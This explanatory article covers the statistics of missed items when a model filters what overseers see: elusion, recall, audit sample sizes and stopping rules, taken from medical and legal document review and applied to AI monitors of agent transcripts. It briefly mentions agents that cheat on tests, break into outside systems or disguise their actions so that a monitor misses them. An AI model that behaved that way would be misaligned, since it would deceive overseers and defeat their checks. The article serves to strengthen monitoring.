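# When AI filters what overseers see: how missed items can be measured

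## What counts as a missed item when a model filters what people see?

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. Companies that run them keep transcripts of the agents' messages and the commands they ran. If an agent has cheated on a test or broken into a computer system, the evidence is probably in a transcript, but people cannot read them all. A second model therefore reads the transcripts and picks out a few for human review. OpenAI's monitoring system, for instance, covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations went to human reviewers.

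An overseer who relies on a model to filter transcripts reads a few hundred and has to form a judgement about millions. The overseer doesn't see the transcripts the model wrongly held back, and the ones that remain look much the same without them. Estimating how many were wrongly held back is a statistical problem that medical researchers and lawyers were working on long before there were AI agents to monitor.

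A filter is a model, or a chain of models and rules, that determines which items people see. A relevant item is one that the people in charge would want to see. In medicine, filters help with systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the research on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Reviewers search databases, get back thousands of abstracts and reject most of them, and a model can now do part of that screening. The items are mostly abstracts, and an abstract is relevant if its study belongs in the review. In AI oversight, the filter is a monitor, a model that reads records of an agent's actions and flags some for people. A record is relevant if it shows harmful or otherwise worrying behaviour. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends such tools to people who test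 agents, because agents now work on tasks for longer and produce more than testers can check by hand.

Misses are well studied in abstract screening, largely because reviewers who screen without a model label every record by hand. Researchers can then replay the screening with a model in charge and see exactly which studies it would have lost, as Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) explain in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. Researchers also study misses because a review that misses studies has a higher risk of bias, since the lost trials may differ from the ones that the reviewers found. Nobody has read every transcript in a stream of millions, so monitors have no comparable set of labels.

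Missed items also matter in lawsuits, where a party must often search its own files and hand over the relevant documents, and the opposing party has good reason to doubt that the search was thorough. In 1985, Blair and Maron studied lawyers' searches of about 40,000 documents and found that the lawyers thought they were retrieving about 75% of the relevant evidence but were actually retrieving about 20%. Much of this work is now called technology-assisted review, in which a model ranks or selects the documents that people read.

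### The basic measures

In a made-up stream of 1,000,000 transcripts, 200 are relevant. The filter passes on 10,000 transcripts, including 100 of the relevant ones. We assume for now that people read everything they receive and judge it correctly.

| | Passed on to people | Rejected by the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Not relevant | 9,900 | 989,900 | 999,800 |
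| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are relevant, here 200 in a million, or 0.02%. Recall is the share of relevant items that the filter passed on, here 100 out of 200, or 50%. Medical papers often call this sensitivity. The miss rate is one minus recall, so it is also 50%. The 990,000 transcripts that the filter did not pass on form the rejected pool, which other writers call the excluded pool or the null set. Elusion is the share of the rejected pool that is relevant, here 100 out of 990,000, or about 0.01%.

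The miss rate divides the 100 lost transcripts by the 200 the filter should have found, which gives 50%, while elusion divides the same 100 by the 990,000 the filter rejected, which gives about 0.01%. A company could therefore truthfully report that 99.99% of its filter's rejections were correct even though the filter missed half of what it was meant to find.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The filter in the table handles 99% of transcripts correctly, counting both the relevant ones it passes on and the irrelevant ones it rejects. A filter that rejected every transcript would score 99.98%. Elusion does fall as a filter improves, but in a stream like this it changes very little. It would be zero for a perfect filter and only about 0.02% for one that sent people 10,000 irrelevant transcripts and lost all 200 relevant ones.

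To get from elusion to recall one needs the size of the rejected pool and the number of relevant items found:

recall = items found ÷ (items found + elusion × size of the rejected pool)

With the figures in the table, this gives 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or 50%. If 9,900 of the 10,000 transcripts passed on had been relevant, the same elusion of 0.01% would have meant a recall of 99%. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) express this relation in shares, with the miss rate equal to elusion times the share of items rejected, divided by prevalence. Because of the division by prevalence, a low elusion can still mean a high miss rate when relevant items are rare. In their example, 1% of items are relevant and an audit establishes that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the whole collection, which guarantees a recall of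 only 50%.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen illustrate the point with a figure about reviewers who stop reading a ranked list once relevant abstracts become scarce. It shows two screenings in which 2% of the unread documents are relevant. In one, the model ranked well and 74% of the documents people read were relevant; in the other, only 26% were. Suppose each collection holds 1,000 abstracts, 92 of them relevant (these counts are illustrative and not from the paper). With the better ranking, the reviewers stop after 100 abstracts, having found 74 relevant ones and left 18 among the other 900. With the worse ranking, they stop after 300, having found 78 and left 14 among the other 700. Recall is 80% in the first collection and 85% in the second, a difference the reviewers could not detect from the 2% figure. The better model has slightly lower recall because its users stopped earlier and left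 more abstracts unread.

The same pattern appears in real document review. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP compared two workflows on the same documents from a public opioid archive. One used a generative AI tool, and the other used a team of 24 people who read documents selected by a ranking model. Keeling, who led the study, reports in *Results Are In*, a post on the tool vendor's blog, that the team's workflow had an elusion of 3% and a recall of 64%. So 97% of the documents it set aside were irrelevant, but it still missed more than a third of the relevant ones. The AI tool had an elusion of 1% and a recall of 88%. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the collection held 45,004 documents, and the recall figures come from a random sample of 1,000 in which an expert found 73 relevant. With so few relevant documents, each recall figure could be off by several points, and the 64% by about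 ten. Relevant documents were also far more common in this collection, at about 7%, than harmful transcripts are in the made-up stream. When relevant items are rarer, elusion can be even lower while recall is just as poor.

All these measures assume that each item is either relevant or not. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, call this a "convenient fiction". Experts disagree about individual documents, and they would surely disagree about whether some transcripts show an agent misbehaving or just making a mistake. But the assumption is hard to avoid, because calculating a miss rate requires a count of the missed items.

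### Four places where an item can be lost

A relevant transcript can drop out at four points: it may never enter the stream that the filter scans, the filter may reject it, a later filter may drop it, or a person may see it and dismiss it. The table covers only the second of these. A recall figure for one point does not measure losses at the other three.

A loss before the filter is the easiest to overlook, because checking the filter's work won't uncover it. A trial may be in a journal that the reviewers' databases don't cover, or an agent may run on a server that keeps no logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for agents that had broken into outside systems left out a set of transcripts containing a further incident. To measure this kind of loss, people need to compare what reached the filter with an independent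 list of what should have reached it, such as billing records for every agent run.

Recall estimates in legal practice can easily leave out relevant documents that earlier filtering removed. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case about chicken, the U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois, set out a detailed method for estimating recall. The method starts from the documents that remain after keyword searches and other culling, and the order states that it takes the completeness of this collection as already established. Elsewhere in the order, the court addressed completeness by requiring the parties to negotiate their search terms and disclose any files they could not open, for example because of encryption. But a relevant document that contained none of the agreed keywords would not lower the recall estimate. Maura Grossman signed the order as the court's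 special master, an expert whom a judge appoints to manage part of a case. Three years later, Grossman and Cormack criticized vendors who ignore documents lost to keyword culling when they calculate recall.

When the filter itself rejects a relevant item, people have to look for it in the rejected pool. The usual tool is an audit sample, a set of items drawn at random by a known rule, which people judge to measure the filter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the items the filter passed on can never, on their own, give a useful limit on what it missed, even if people label every one of those items. This is because the 10,000 transcripts in the example would look the same to their readers whether the rejected pool held no relevant transcripts or 50,000.

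Many systems use filters in a chain, starting with a scan that uses little compute, followed by a more careful model that reads whatever the scan lets through. Anthropic did this when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million went on to its Claude model for review. The recall of the whole chain is the product of the recall at each stage. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, a ranking model with 80% and human reviewers with 75%. Together they find 70% × 80% × 75% = 42% of the relevant documents, much less than the 70% that the weakest of the three would find alone. This calculation is exact only if each stage's recall is measured on the relevant items that reached it. A model's recall on a fresh test set may differ from its recall on items that an earlier filter has already selected.

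Suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the example go to a second model, which passes 500 of them on to people. It receives 100 relevant transcripts and keeps 80, so its recall is 80% on its own input, but only 40% of the original 200 relevant transcripts are left. The second model rejects 9,500 transcripts, 20 of them relevant. The proportion of relevant items in this rejected pool is about twenty times that in the first filter's. If an auditor combined the two pools and sampled at random, fewer than one in a hundred of the sampled transcripts would come from the second model's pool. The auditor would learn almost nothing about the second model, which is a good reason to sample each pool separately.

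Finally, a reviewer may open a relevant item and fail to recognise it. If the reviewers in the example recognise 60 of the 80 relevant transcripts that reach them, the whole process has found 60 of the 200 relevant transcripts, a recall of 30%.

Besides the expert's sample of the whole collection, the Redgrave study included a standard check on the 24-person team's workflow, a random sample of the documents that the ranking model had left unread. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence, quotes the result. The random sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%, while the expert's sample put it at 64%. The figures differ because the team had opened relevant documents and marked them as irrelevant, so those documents were not in the unread pile. The ranking model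 then learned from the wrong labels.

The word elusion is used for both situations, so anyone who receives an elusion figure has to ask which documents it covers. *Review validation statistics*, from the software company Relativity, defines elusion over documents that the model predicts are irrelevant and nobody has labelled by hand. Keeling's 3% covers everything the workflow treated as irrelevant, including documents that people had read and dismissed.

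To find relevant items that people wrongly dismissed, someone has to judge the dismissed items again without knowing that a colleague rejected them. The Broiler Chicken order calls for separate random samples of the documents that the review found relevant, those that people read and dismissed, and those that the model excluded from reading. The party then mixes the samples and removes every sign of where each document came from, and a lawyer who knows the case judges them all. Multiplying each group's size by the share of its sample that the lawyer considers relevant gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the group contains.

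ACEDS applies this method to a hypothetical collection of 5,000,000 documents. People have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and 4,000,000 remain unread. Based on the unread sample, an estimated 80,000 relevant documents were missed, which gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. The other two samples show that only 90% of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant too. Recall falls to 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. A 40% error rate among dismissals is a severe assumption, and the article's writer, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs, who gain from stricter checks. But even a modest error rate can account for more missed documents than the unread pile does, because people usually dismiss far more documents than they accept. Judges in two later federal cases, one about assaults on Uber passengers and one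 about insulin prices, refused to let defendants sample only the unread pile and required them to sample all three.

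## How many rejected items must people check?

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's theorem about labels on passed-on items concerns an auditor who wants an upper limit on the number of relevant items in the rejected pool. The auditor may label every passed-on item and use any amount of unlabelled data, but never judges a rejected item. According to the theorem, if the limit has to be correct at least 95% of the time, whichever items are relevant, the auditor must report a limit as large as the whole rejected pool at least 95% of the time. In the made-up stream of a million transcripts, the auditor could say only that the filter missed at most 990,000 relevant transcripts, the number it rejected.

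The proof compares the real world with an imagined one in which the passed-on items are the same but every rejected item is relevant. An auditor who judges only passed-on items sees the same thing in both worlds, and so reports the same upper limit on the number of missed items. In the imagined world, any limit smaller than the whole rejected pool is wrong. An auditor who is right 95% of the time there must report the whole pool 95% of the time, and will do the same in the real world.

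An auditor could reasonably assume that relevant items become rarer as the filter's score falls, and extrapolate from the passed-on items to the rejected ones. The estimate would then depend on that assumption, which the auditor cannot test using labels on passed-on items. The assumption would fail for a kind of misbehaviour that the filter doesn't recognise, since those transcripts would get low scores however serious the misbehaviour was.

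An auditor can solve the problem by checking a random sample of the rejected pool. In the second world, the first rejected item the auditor opened would be relevant. An auditor who opens 300 items and finds none relevant can rule out that world and any other in which more than about 1% of the pool is relevant.

### The elusion test

Lawyers call this kind of sample an elusion test. Roitblat (2007) introduced elusion as a measure in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, partly because recall took so much work to estimate. Roitblat calculated that estimating recall to within three percentage points at 98% confidence can take 1,508 relevant documents. If 1% of a collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 randomly chosen documents to find that many.

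Roitblat proposed an easier check, borrowed from factories that inspect samples of their products. Reviewers draw 200 documents at random from those the search did not retrieve. If any is relevant, they revise the search to catch it and draw a new sample. They accept the search once a sample contains no relevant documents. Such a sample gives 98% confidence that at most 2% of the unretrieved documents are relevant.

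The sample size depends on the confidence level and on the share of relevant documents that reviewers will tolerate among the rejected ones, but not on the size of the collection. Roitblat counts this as an advantage, and it does limit how many documents people must check. But the same tolerated share allows more missed items when more are rejected. A 2% share is 100 of 5,000 rejected documents, but 19,800 of 990,000 rejected transcripts.

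Courts have since ordered elusion tests. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the parties had agreed to search by keyword, but the plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the documents that contained none of the keywords. The defendants objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs, reasoning that every search misses some relevant documents and that a random sample of the documents a search rejects is the way to estimate how many. The plaintiffs had proposed a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents.

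In a patent case in the same court, the company Deal Genius redid its email search and handed over 54 documents. It then checked 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. Favro, the special master, notes in the order, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), that parties may agree to stop searching if elusion is below a benchmark such as 2%. But Favro adds that when the rejected pool is large and relevant documents are rare, more searching may be worthwhile even if elusion is low.

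Two of the 2,397 rejected documents sampled were relevant, which suggests about 490 relevant documents in the whole rejected pool, nine times as many as the new search had produced. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two documents, and an exact 95% range runs from about 60 to nearly 1,800. A benchmark that allowed 2% of the rejected documents to be relevant would have let the company leave behind more than 11,000 relevant ones. One extra search term then brought up 28 documents, all of them relevant, and Favro ordered the company to review the results of another term.

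Samples of about 2,400 documents are common in legal cases, and Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, trace them to a misunderstanding. A sample of that size can estimate any share of a collection to within two percentage points, but lawyers often think it can estimate the number of relevant documents to within 2%. In a stream of a million transcripts with 200 relevant ones, two percentage points is 20,000 transcripts. Grossman and Cormack imagine asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably nobody would say yes, and the survey would show only that fewer than 57,000 of 38 million Canadians were diagnosed that day.

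The test works for any filter because it needs only the list of rejected items and people's judgements of a sample. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law journal article forthcoming in 2026, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues treat generative AI as a new way of classifying documents within the established process, and recommend validating it too. They also complain that litigants cannot measure their searches against a standard because federal courts have said too little about what counts as a successful search.

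### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share p of the rejected pool is relevant and that an auditor draws n items at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − p of producing an irrelevant item, so the chance that all n are irrelevant is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate, written δ (delta) and usually set at 5%, and rules out every p that would have made a clean sample less likely than δ. The largest p left over is the one for which (1 − p)^n = δ, so

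upper bound on elusion = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 300 clean checks and a 5% error rate, the bound is 0.99%. A well-known shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the bound at 95% confidence as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of clean checks. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule gives a bound of about 1% for 300 clean checks and 0.1% for 3,000.

The 95% means that if more than 1% of the pool were relevant, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no relevant items. It is not the probability that this particular filter's elusion is below 1%, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the audit.

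Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari list the number of clean checks needed for several targets. The last column is for an auditor who tests ten versions of a filter and wants all ten bounds to hold at once, so the auditor allots each bound a tenth of the 5% error rate.

| Elusion is at most | Clean checks, one filter | Clean checks per filter, ten filters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
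| 2% | 149 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 |

Published bounds are sometimes slightly higher than those from the rule of three. For a sample of 1,600 documents with no missed items, Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%, while the rule gives 0.19%. The calculator they recommend produces a two-sided range, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction instead of 5% in one, so the 3 in the rule becomes 3.7.

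None of these samples is large enough to reveal much about the made-up stream. After 300 clean checks, the rejected pool could still contain about 9,800 relevant transcripts, while the filter found only 100. If the pool of 990,000 instead contained 100 relevant transcripts, a random sample of 300 would still have a 97% chance of including none of them.

### Exact bounds for a finite pool

The formula above treats the draws as independent, as if the auditor put each item back before drawing the next. In practice, nobody checks the same transcript twice. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If M of the N₀ rejected items are relevant, the chance that n different items include none of them is

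(N₀ − M)/N₀ × (N₀ − M − 1)/(N₀ − 1) × … , with n factors in all.

The upper bound is the largest M for which this chance is at least δ. If the sample contains k relevant items, the auditor instead uses the chance of drawing k or fewer. The binomial formula for independent draws extends to such samples in the same way.

In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a filter sorts 100,000 sentences, passing 30,000 and rejecting 70,000. The auditor checks 300 of the rejected sentences and uses an error rate of 2.5%, saving the other 2.5% for a second sample. If none of the 300 is relevant, the filter missed at most 853 sentences. If one is relevant, the bound rises to 1,287, and if two are, to 1,668. The simpler binomial formula gives 856 when none is relevant, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. It matters more when people check a large part of the pool, because each item they check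 leaves one fewer that could be a miss.

Suppose the target is at most 1,000 misses, or 1% of the collection. If the auditor checks 300 rejected sentences, the filter passes only if none of them is relevant, so even a good filter can easily fail. A filter that missed 233 sentences, less than a quarter of the number allowed, would pass only 37% of the time, because one in 300 of its rejected sentences is relevant. With 1,000 checks, the auditor could find up to six relevant sentences and still establish the same limit, and this filter would pass about 95% of the time. The auditor has to choose the larger sample in advance, because extending a small one after finding a relevant sentence changes the error rate.

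An auditor could also sample the whole collection instead of only the rejected pool, but this would take more checks. Matching the clean result from 300 rejected sentences would take about 431 checks, because 30% of them would fall on passed-on sentences, which can't be misses. Sampling only the rejected pool avoids more checks when a filter passes on most of what it sees, and almost none when a monitor rejects 99% of transcripts.

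### From missed items to recall

With at most 853 misses, recall is at least 88% if the filter passed on 6,000 relevant sentences, but could be as low as 37% if it passed on 500. People who judge everything the filter passes on already know how many of those sentences are relevant. Otherwise, they also need to sample the passed-on sentences to estimate that number.

In the same example, the auditor draws 500 of the 30,000 passed-on sentences and finds that 100 are relevant. The best estimate is that 6,000 of the passed-on sentences are relevant, and the exact lower bound, at an error rate of 2.5%, is 4,983. Putting this together with the clean sample from the rejected pool gives

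recall ≥ 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853) = 85%

Each of the two bounds is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both are right at least 95% of the time. The result is cautious because it combines the lowest plausible number of finds with the highest plausible number of misses. One relevant sentence among the 300 rejected ones would reduce the lower bound on recall to 79%, and two would reduce it to 75%.

For legal reviews in which people also read and dismiss documents, Grossman and Cormack suggest dividing the customary 2,400 checks unevenly: 400 from the documents the review marked as relevant, 400 from those that people dismissed and 1,600 from those the model excluded. Relevant documents are common in the first group and fairly common in the second, so 400 checks measure their share of each group to within a few percentage points. They are rare in the excluded pool, where even 1,600 checks may find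 none. Grossman and Cormack accept that the result for that pool is only a coarse upper limit on the share of relevant documents.

There is a more direct test of recall. The auditor takes n relevant items, drawn at random from all the relevant items in the collection, and looks up whether the filter passed them on. If recall is R, the chance that the filter passed on all n is R^n. By the same reasoning as before, if all n got through, then

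recall ≥ δ^(1/n)

or 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. Ten relevant items that all got through establish a recall of at least 74%. It takes 59 to establish 95%, and 299 to establish 99%. If the filter missed one of the 59, the bound drops from 95% to 92%.

These samples are small because they contain only relevant items. But those items are hard to collect, because they must be drawn at random from all relevant items, including those the filter rejected. Items found by reading the filter's output are useless here, because the filter passed them all. In the made-up stream, where 200 transcripts in a million are relevant, people would have to read about 295,000 random transcripts to collect 59 relevant ones.

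Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe how an auditor can learn more from relevant items they already have. The auditor generates variants of each item, such as paraphrases or copies with spelling mistakes, and records for how many items the filter fails to flag at least one variant. If this happens for none of 300 relevant items, the auditor can conclude, with an error rate of 2.5%, that it would happen for at most about 1.2% of relevant items in general. The bound covers only the kinds of variation the auditor chose to generate, so it would not apply to an agent that disguised its actions in some other way.

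### Why a cleverer audit cannot save much

Faced with 990,000 rejected transcripts, an auditor might hope to do better than plain random sampling, for example by letting each result decide where to look next. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that there is little to gain when the aim is to rule out misses. Their theorem covers any audit that seeks to certify that a filter missed fewer than m items. The audit may choose items one at a time, use randomness and label the entire passed-on pool. It must issue a false certificate with a probability of at most δ, and it must usually certify a filter that missed nothing. Writing β for the chance that it fails to certify such a filter, the average number of rejected items it has to inspect is at least

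(1 − β − δ) × N₀ ÷ m

The proof again compares two cases that can look the same to the audit. Suppose first that the filter missed nothing and that the audit inspects T rejected items before it issues the certificate. Now suppose instead that m of the N₀ rejected items, chosen at random, are relevant. Each inspected item has an m in N₀ chance of being one of them, so the chance that the audit finds any is at most T × m ÷ N₀. If it finds none, it sees the same results as before and issues the same certificate, which is now false. To keep false certificates rare, T must be large enough that the audit would probably find one of the m items, which takes on the order of N₀ ÷ m checks.

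Plain random sampling comes close to this minimum. It can rule out m or more misses with N₀ × (1 − δ^(1/m)) clean checks. The table applies this formula to the made-up stream at 95% confidence. The last column assumes people read all the passed-on transcripts and found 100 relevant ones.

| Misses to rule out | Clean checks | Share of the rejected pool | Recall is then at least |
|---|---|---|---|
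| 100 or more | 29,200 | 3% | 50% |
| 26 or more | 107,700 | 11% | 80% |
| 12 or more | 218,700 | 22% | 90% |
| 1 or more | 940,500 | 95% | 100% |

For the first row, the theorem implies that any audit that always certifies a perfect filter needs at least about 9,400 checks, so the best possible design would save about two thirds of the checks that random sampling needs. For the last row, the minimum is 940,500, the same as for random sampling, so no design saves any checks. Checking the more suspicious rejected transcripts first may find misses sooner, but it cannot take fewer checks than the minimum if the guarantee has to hold wherever the misses are.

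Even the first row would require people to read about 29 times as many items as the roughly 1,000 conversations that reached human reviewers in five months of OpenAI's monitoring. That reading would establish only that the filter catches half of what it should.

The table also assumes that no check finds a missed item. The filter in the example missed 100 transcripts, so a sample of 29,200 would contain about three of them on average and would contain none only about one time in twenty. After finding three, the auditor could say that the filter missed at most about 260 transcripts and that its recall was at least 28%, compared with a true recall of 50%.

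### What the bounds take for granted

All these guarantees require people to finalize the filter and the audit rule before they see the audit labels. Suppose an auditor checks 300 rejected sentences, finds two relevant ones and adds a rule to the filter that catches exactly those two. The filter now has no misses among those 300 sentences, so the bound seems to fall from 1,668 to 853. But the new rule may catch hardly anything in the other 69,700. The auditor can use the two misses to improve the filter, but then needs a fresh sample to measure the improved version.

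Roitblat's procedure draws a fresh sample after each revision, but it continues until a sample contains no relevant documents, so each round is another chance to pass by luck. If 2% of the rejected documents are relevant and the revisions barely help, a sample of 200 will contain no relevant documents a little under 2% of the time. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such sample is about 16%. Roitblat mentions this extra error in a footnote, calls it small and suggests a higher confidence level to compensate. The extra error is small for two or three rounds, but an auditor who expects more can divide the allowed error rate among them in advance.

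Recall estimates have the same weakness. Reviewers often re-estimate recall after every batch of documents and stop as soon as the estimate reaches their target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that true recall at that point is below the target on average.

Auditors can still compare several versions of a filter, as long as they list the versions beforehand. In another example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, three versions pass on 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection, and each wider version passes on everything the narrower ones do. The auditor checks 300 rejected items for each version, finds no misses and divides the 5% error rate among the three. The missed relevant items then make up at most 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. If the target is 1%, the auditor can choose the 30% version, which meets it and leaves people less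 to read than the 38% version.

If the versions are nested and the target is set in advance, the auditor doesn't have to divide the 5% error rate among the tests. The auditor tests the widest version first and moves to narrower ones until one fails, using the full 5% each time. A narrower version misses at least as much as a wider one, so if one version is inadequate, all narrower ones are too. The auditor therefore ends up with an inadequate version only if the first inadequate one passes its test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

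The bounds also assume that checkers judge every sampled item correctly. In the example with 70,000 rejected sentences, a checker who overlooked the only relevant sentence among the 300 sampled would report an upper limit of 853 misses instead of 1,287.

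## When can reviewers stop reading a ranked list?

The audits in the previous section measure a filter that has already rejected items. In much abstract screening and legal review, the model only ranks the items, and people read from the top and decide when to stop.

Reviewers first label a few items, including at least one relevant one. A model learns from these labels and scores every unread item. Reviewers then judge the highest-scoring batch, the model learns from their decisions and ranks the remaining items again, and the cycle repeats. A typical batch is a few hundred documents, according to Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*.

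When reviewers stop reading a ranked list, the unread items become the rejected pool, and every relevant item among them becomes a miss. Until then, relevant items low on the list are only delayed. A good ranking can save a lot of reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best systems bring up all the relevant abstracts after people have read 5% to 40% of a collection. But researchers know this from replaying finished reviews, where they can see which abstract was the last relevant one, while reviewers in a live review can't tell whether they have reached it.

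An overseer who works down a list of transcripts ranked by suspicion has the same problem. Overseers often stop when time runs out, which limits the work but doesn't show how many problematic transcripts remain unread.

### Stopping when finds become rare

A common rule is to stop after k irrelevant items in a row, with k often set at 50 or 200. The reasoning is that if the 50 most promising items are all irrelevant, the less promising ones below them probably are too.

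A run of 50 irrelevant items is weak evidence, though. Even if the 50 items were a random sample of the unread pool, the exact bound from the previous section would allow up to 5.8% of the pool to be relevant, which is 580 items out of 10,000. A run of 200 would still allow about 150. Runs can also happen by chance: if 1% of the items are relevant and the model has not yet learned anything useful, the next 50 items have a 61% chance of containing no relevant ones.

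Relevant items may also come in clusters. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated hundreds of screenings and often saw plateaus, where reviewers found no new relevant abstracts for a while before the model reached another group of them. They suspect that the model keeps favouring abstracts similar to those it has already learned from. Reviewers who mistake a plateau for the end of the relevant abstracts miss the whole next group.

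As Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, each review has some value of k that would work well, but reviewers can't know it beforehand. Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, add safeguards, such as reading a minimum share of the collection before a run of irrelevant items counts. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, a study of dementia care literature, used a rule of this kind. The safeguards make a very early stop less likely, but reviewers still don't know what recall they have reached.

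Lawyers use several similar rules. Some stop when a batch contains too few relevant documents. If 2% of the last batch was relevant, reviewers will have to read about 50 documents to find the next relevant one, and at some point the find isn't worth that much reading. This is a reasonable way to limit spending, but it isn't tied to recall. In the knee method, reviewers plot the number of relevant documents found against the number read and look for the bend where the curve flattens. Once they have found at least 150, they stop when the curve is six times as steep before the bend as after it. With fewer finds, the method requires a sharper bend. Its inventors designed it for a recall of 70% and did not explain how to adapt it to other targets.

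Under another rule, reviewers stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found. Elusion samples usually contain 2,399 documents, and Yang and colleagues attribute the number's reuse here to an "odd fixation" on it among lawyers.

### Estimating the total in advance

Reviewers can decide when to stop by estimating how many relevant items the collection holds, using a random sample they read before the ranking begins. If 25 of 1,000 sampled items are relevant and the collection holds 20,000 items, the estimate is 500 relevant items, and reviewers who want 95% recall stop after finding 475. Lawyers call this the countdown method.

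Callaghan and Müller-Hansen worked out how the method performs in a collection of 20,000 items, 500 of them relevant. If the sample contains 24 relevant items instead of 25, the estimate falls to 480, the reviewers stop after finding 456, and recall is 91%. If the sample contains 30, the estimate is 600 and the target is 570, which is more than the collection contains, so the reviewers read everything. Over all possible samples, reviewers stop too early 48% of the time and save no work 29% of the time. They reach the target and save some reading only 23% of the time.

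The method fails because it treats a rough estimate as exact, and the estimate becomes more precise only slowly as the sample grows. The researchers who proposed the method for systematic reviews had a public-health search with 804,919 results, of which about 0.05% were relevant. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that estimating the number of relevant results to within 5% would have required screening 638,323 of the search results.

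### Testing what is left

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a test, instead of an estimate, for deciding when to stop. Reviewers follow the ranking until they think they have found nearly everything. Then they read the remaining items in random order. After each item, they calculate how likely their results would be if recall were still below the target, and they stop when that probability falls below 5%.

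Suppose that reviewers had found a relevant items when the random reading began and have found k more since. The target recall is τ (tau). The smallest number of relevant items that the unread pool could have held at the start of the random reading, with recall still below the target, is

K = (a + k) ÷ τ − a + 1, rounded down.

The reviewers then use the hypergeometric distribution to find the chance that n random items from the pool would include k or fewer relevant ones if the pool contained K relevant items.

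Suppose reviewers have found 95 relevant items, have 10,000 items left unread, and have a recall target of 95%. If five of the unread items are relevant, recall is 95 out of 100, exactly on target. If six are relevant, recall is 95 out of 101, or 94.1%. The reviewers therefore have to rule out six or more relevant items among the 10,000, which takes a random sample of about 3,900 with no relevant items in it. If they find one relevant item in the sample, they have to rule out seven or more among the 10,000, and the sample has to grow to about 5,200.

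The reviewers in this example read 39% of the pool to show that it contains few relevant items. That share depends mainly on how many relevant items they had already found, because a 95% target allows more misses when more items have been found.

| Relevant items found | Misses to rule out | Clean checks among 10,000 unread items |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 or more | 7,760 |
| 95 | 6 or more | 3,930 |
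| 950 | 51 or more | 570 |

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen show the same effect in a real collection of 5,999 computer science abstracts, 47 of them relevant. The model ranked the abstracts so well that reviewers would have found 45 of the 47 after reading 970. To confirm 95% recall, they would then have needed about 3,200 clean checks to rule out three or more misses among the other 5,029. In the made-up stream of a million transcripts, where people have found 100 relevant ones, a 95% target would take about 389,000 clean checks.

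The same paper offers a shortcut that needs no random reading. Reviewers treat the last stretch they have read of the ranked list as if it were a random sample. They try every possible starting point for the stretch and use the one that gives the strongest evidence for stopping. If the ranking works, the stretch should contain a higher share of relevant items than the unread pool, so finding few or none there is, if anything, stronger evidence than finding few or none in a random sample. On a plateau the opposite may be true, because the unread pool may hold a group of relevant items that the model has not learned to recognise.

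Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested both versions on 21 collections, mostly from medicine, with 100 simulated screenings of each and a target of 95% recall at 95% confidence. The version with random reading missed the target in 3.3% of screenings and saved 15% of the reading on average. The shortcut missed it in 1% and saved 17%. Stopping after 50 irrelevant items in a row saved 41% of the reading but missed the target in 39% of screenings, and the countdown method missed it in 40%.

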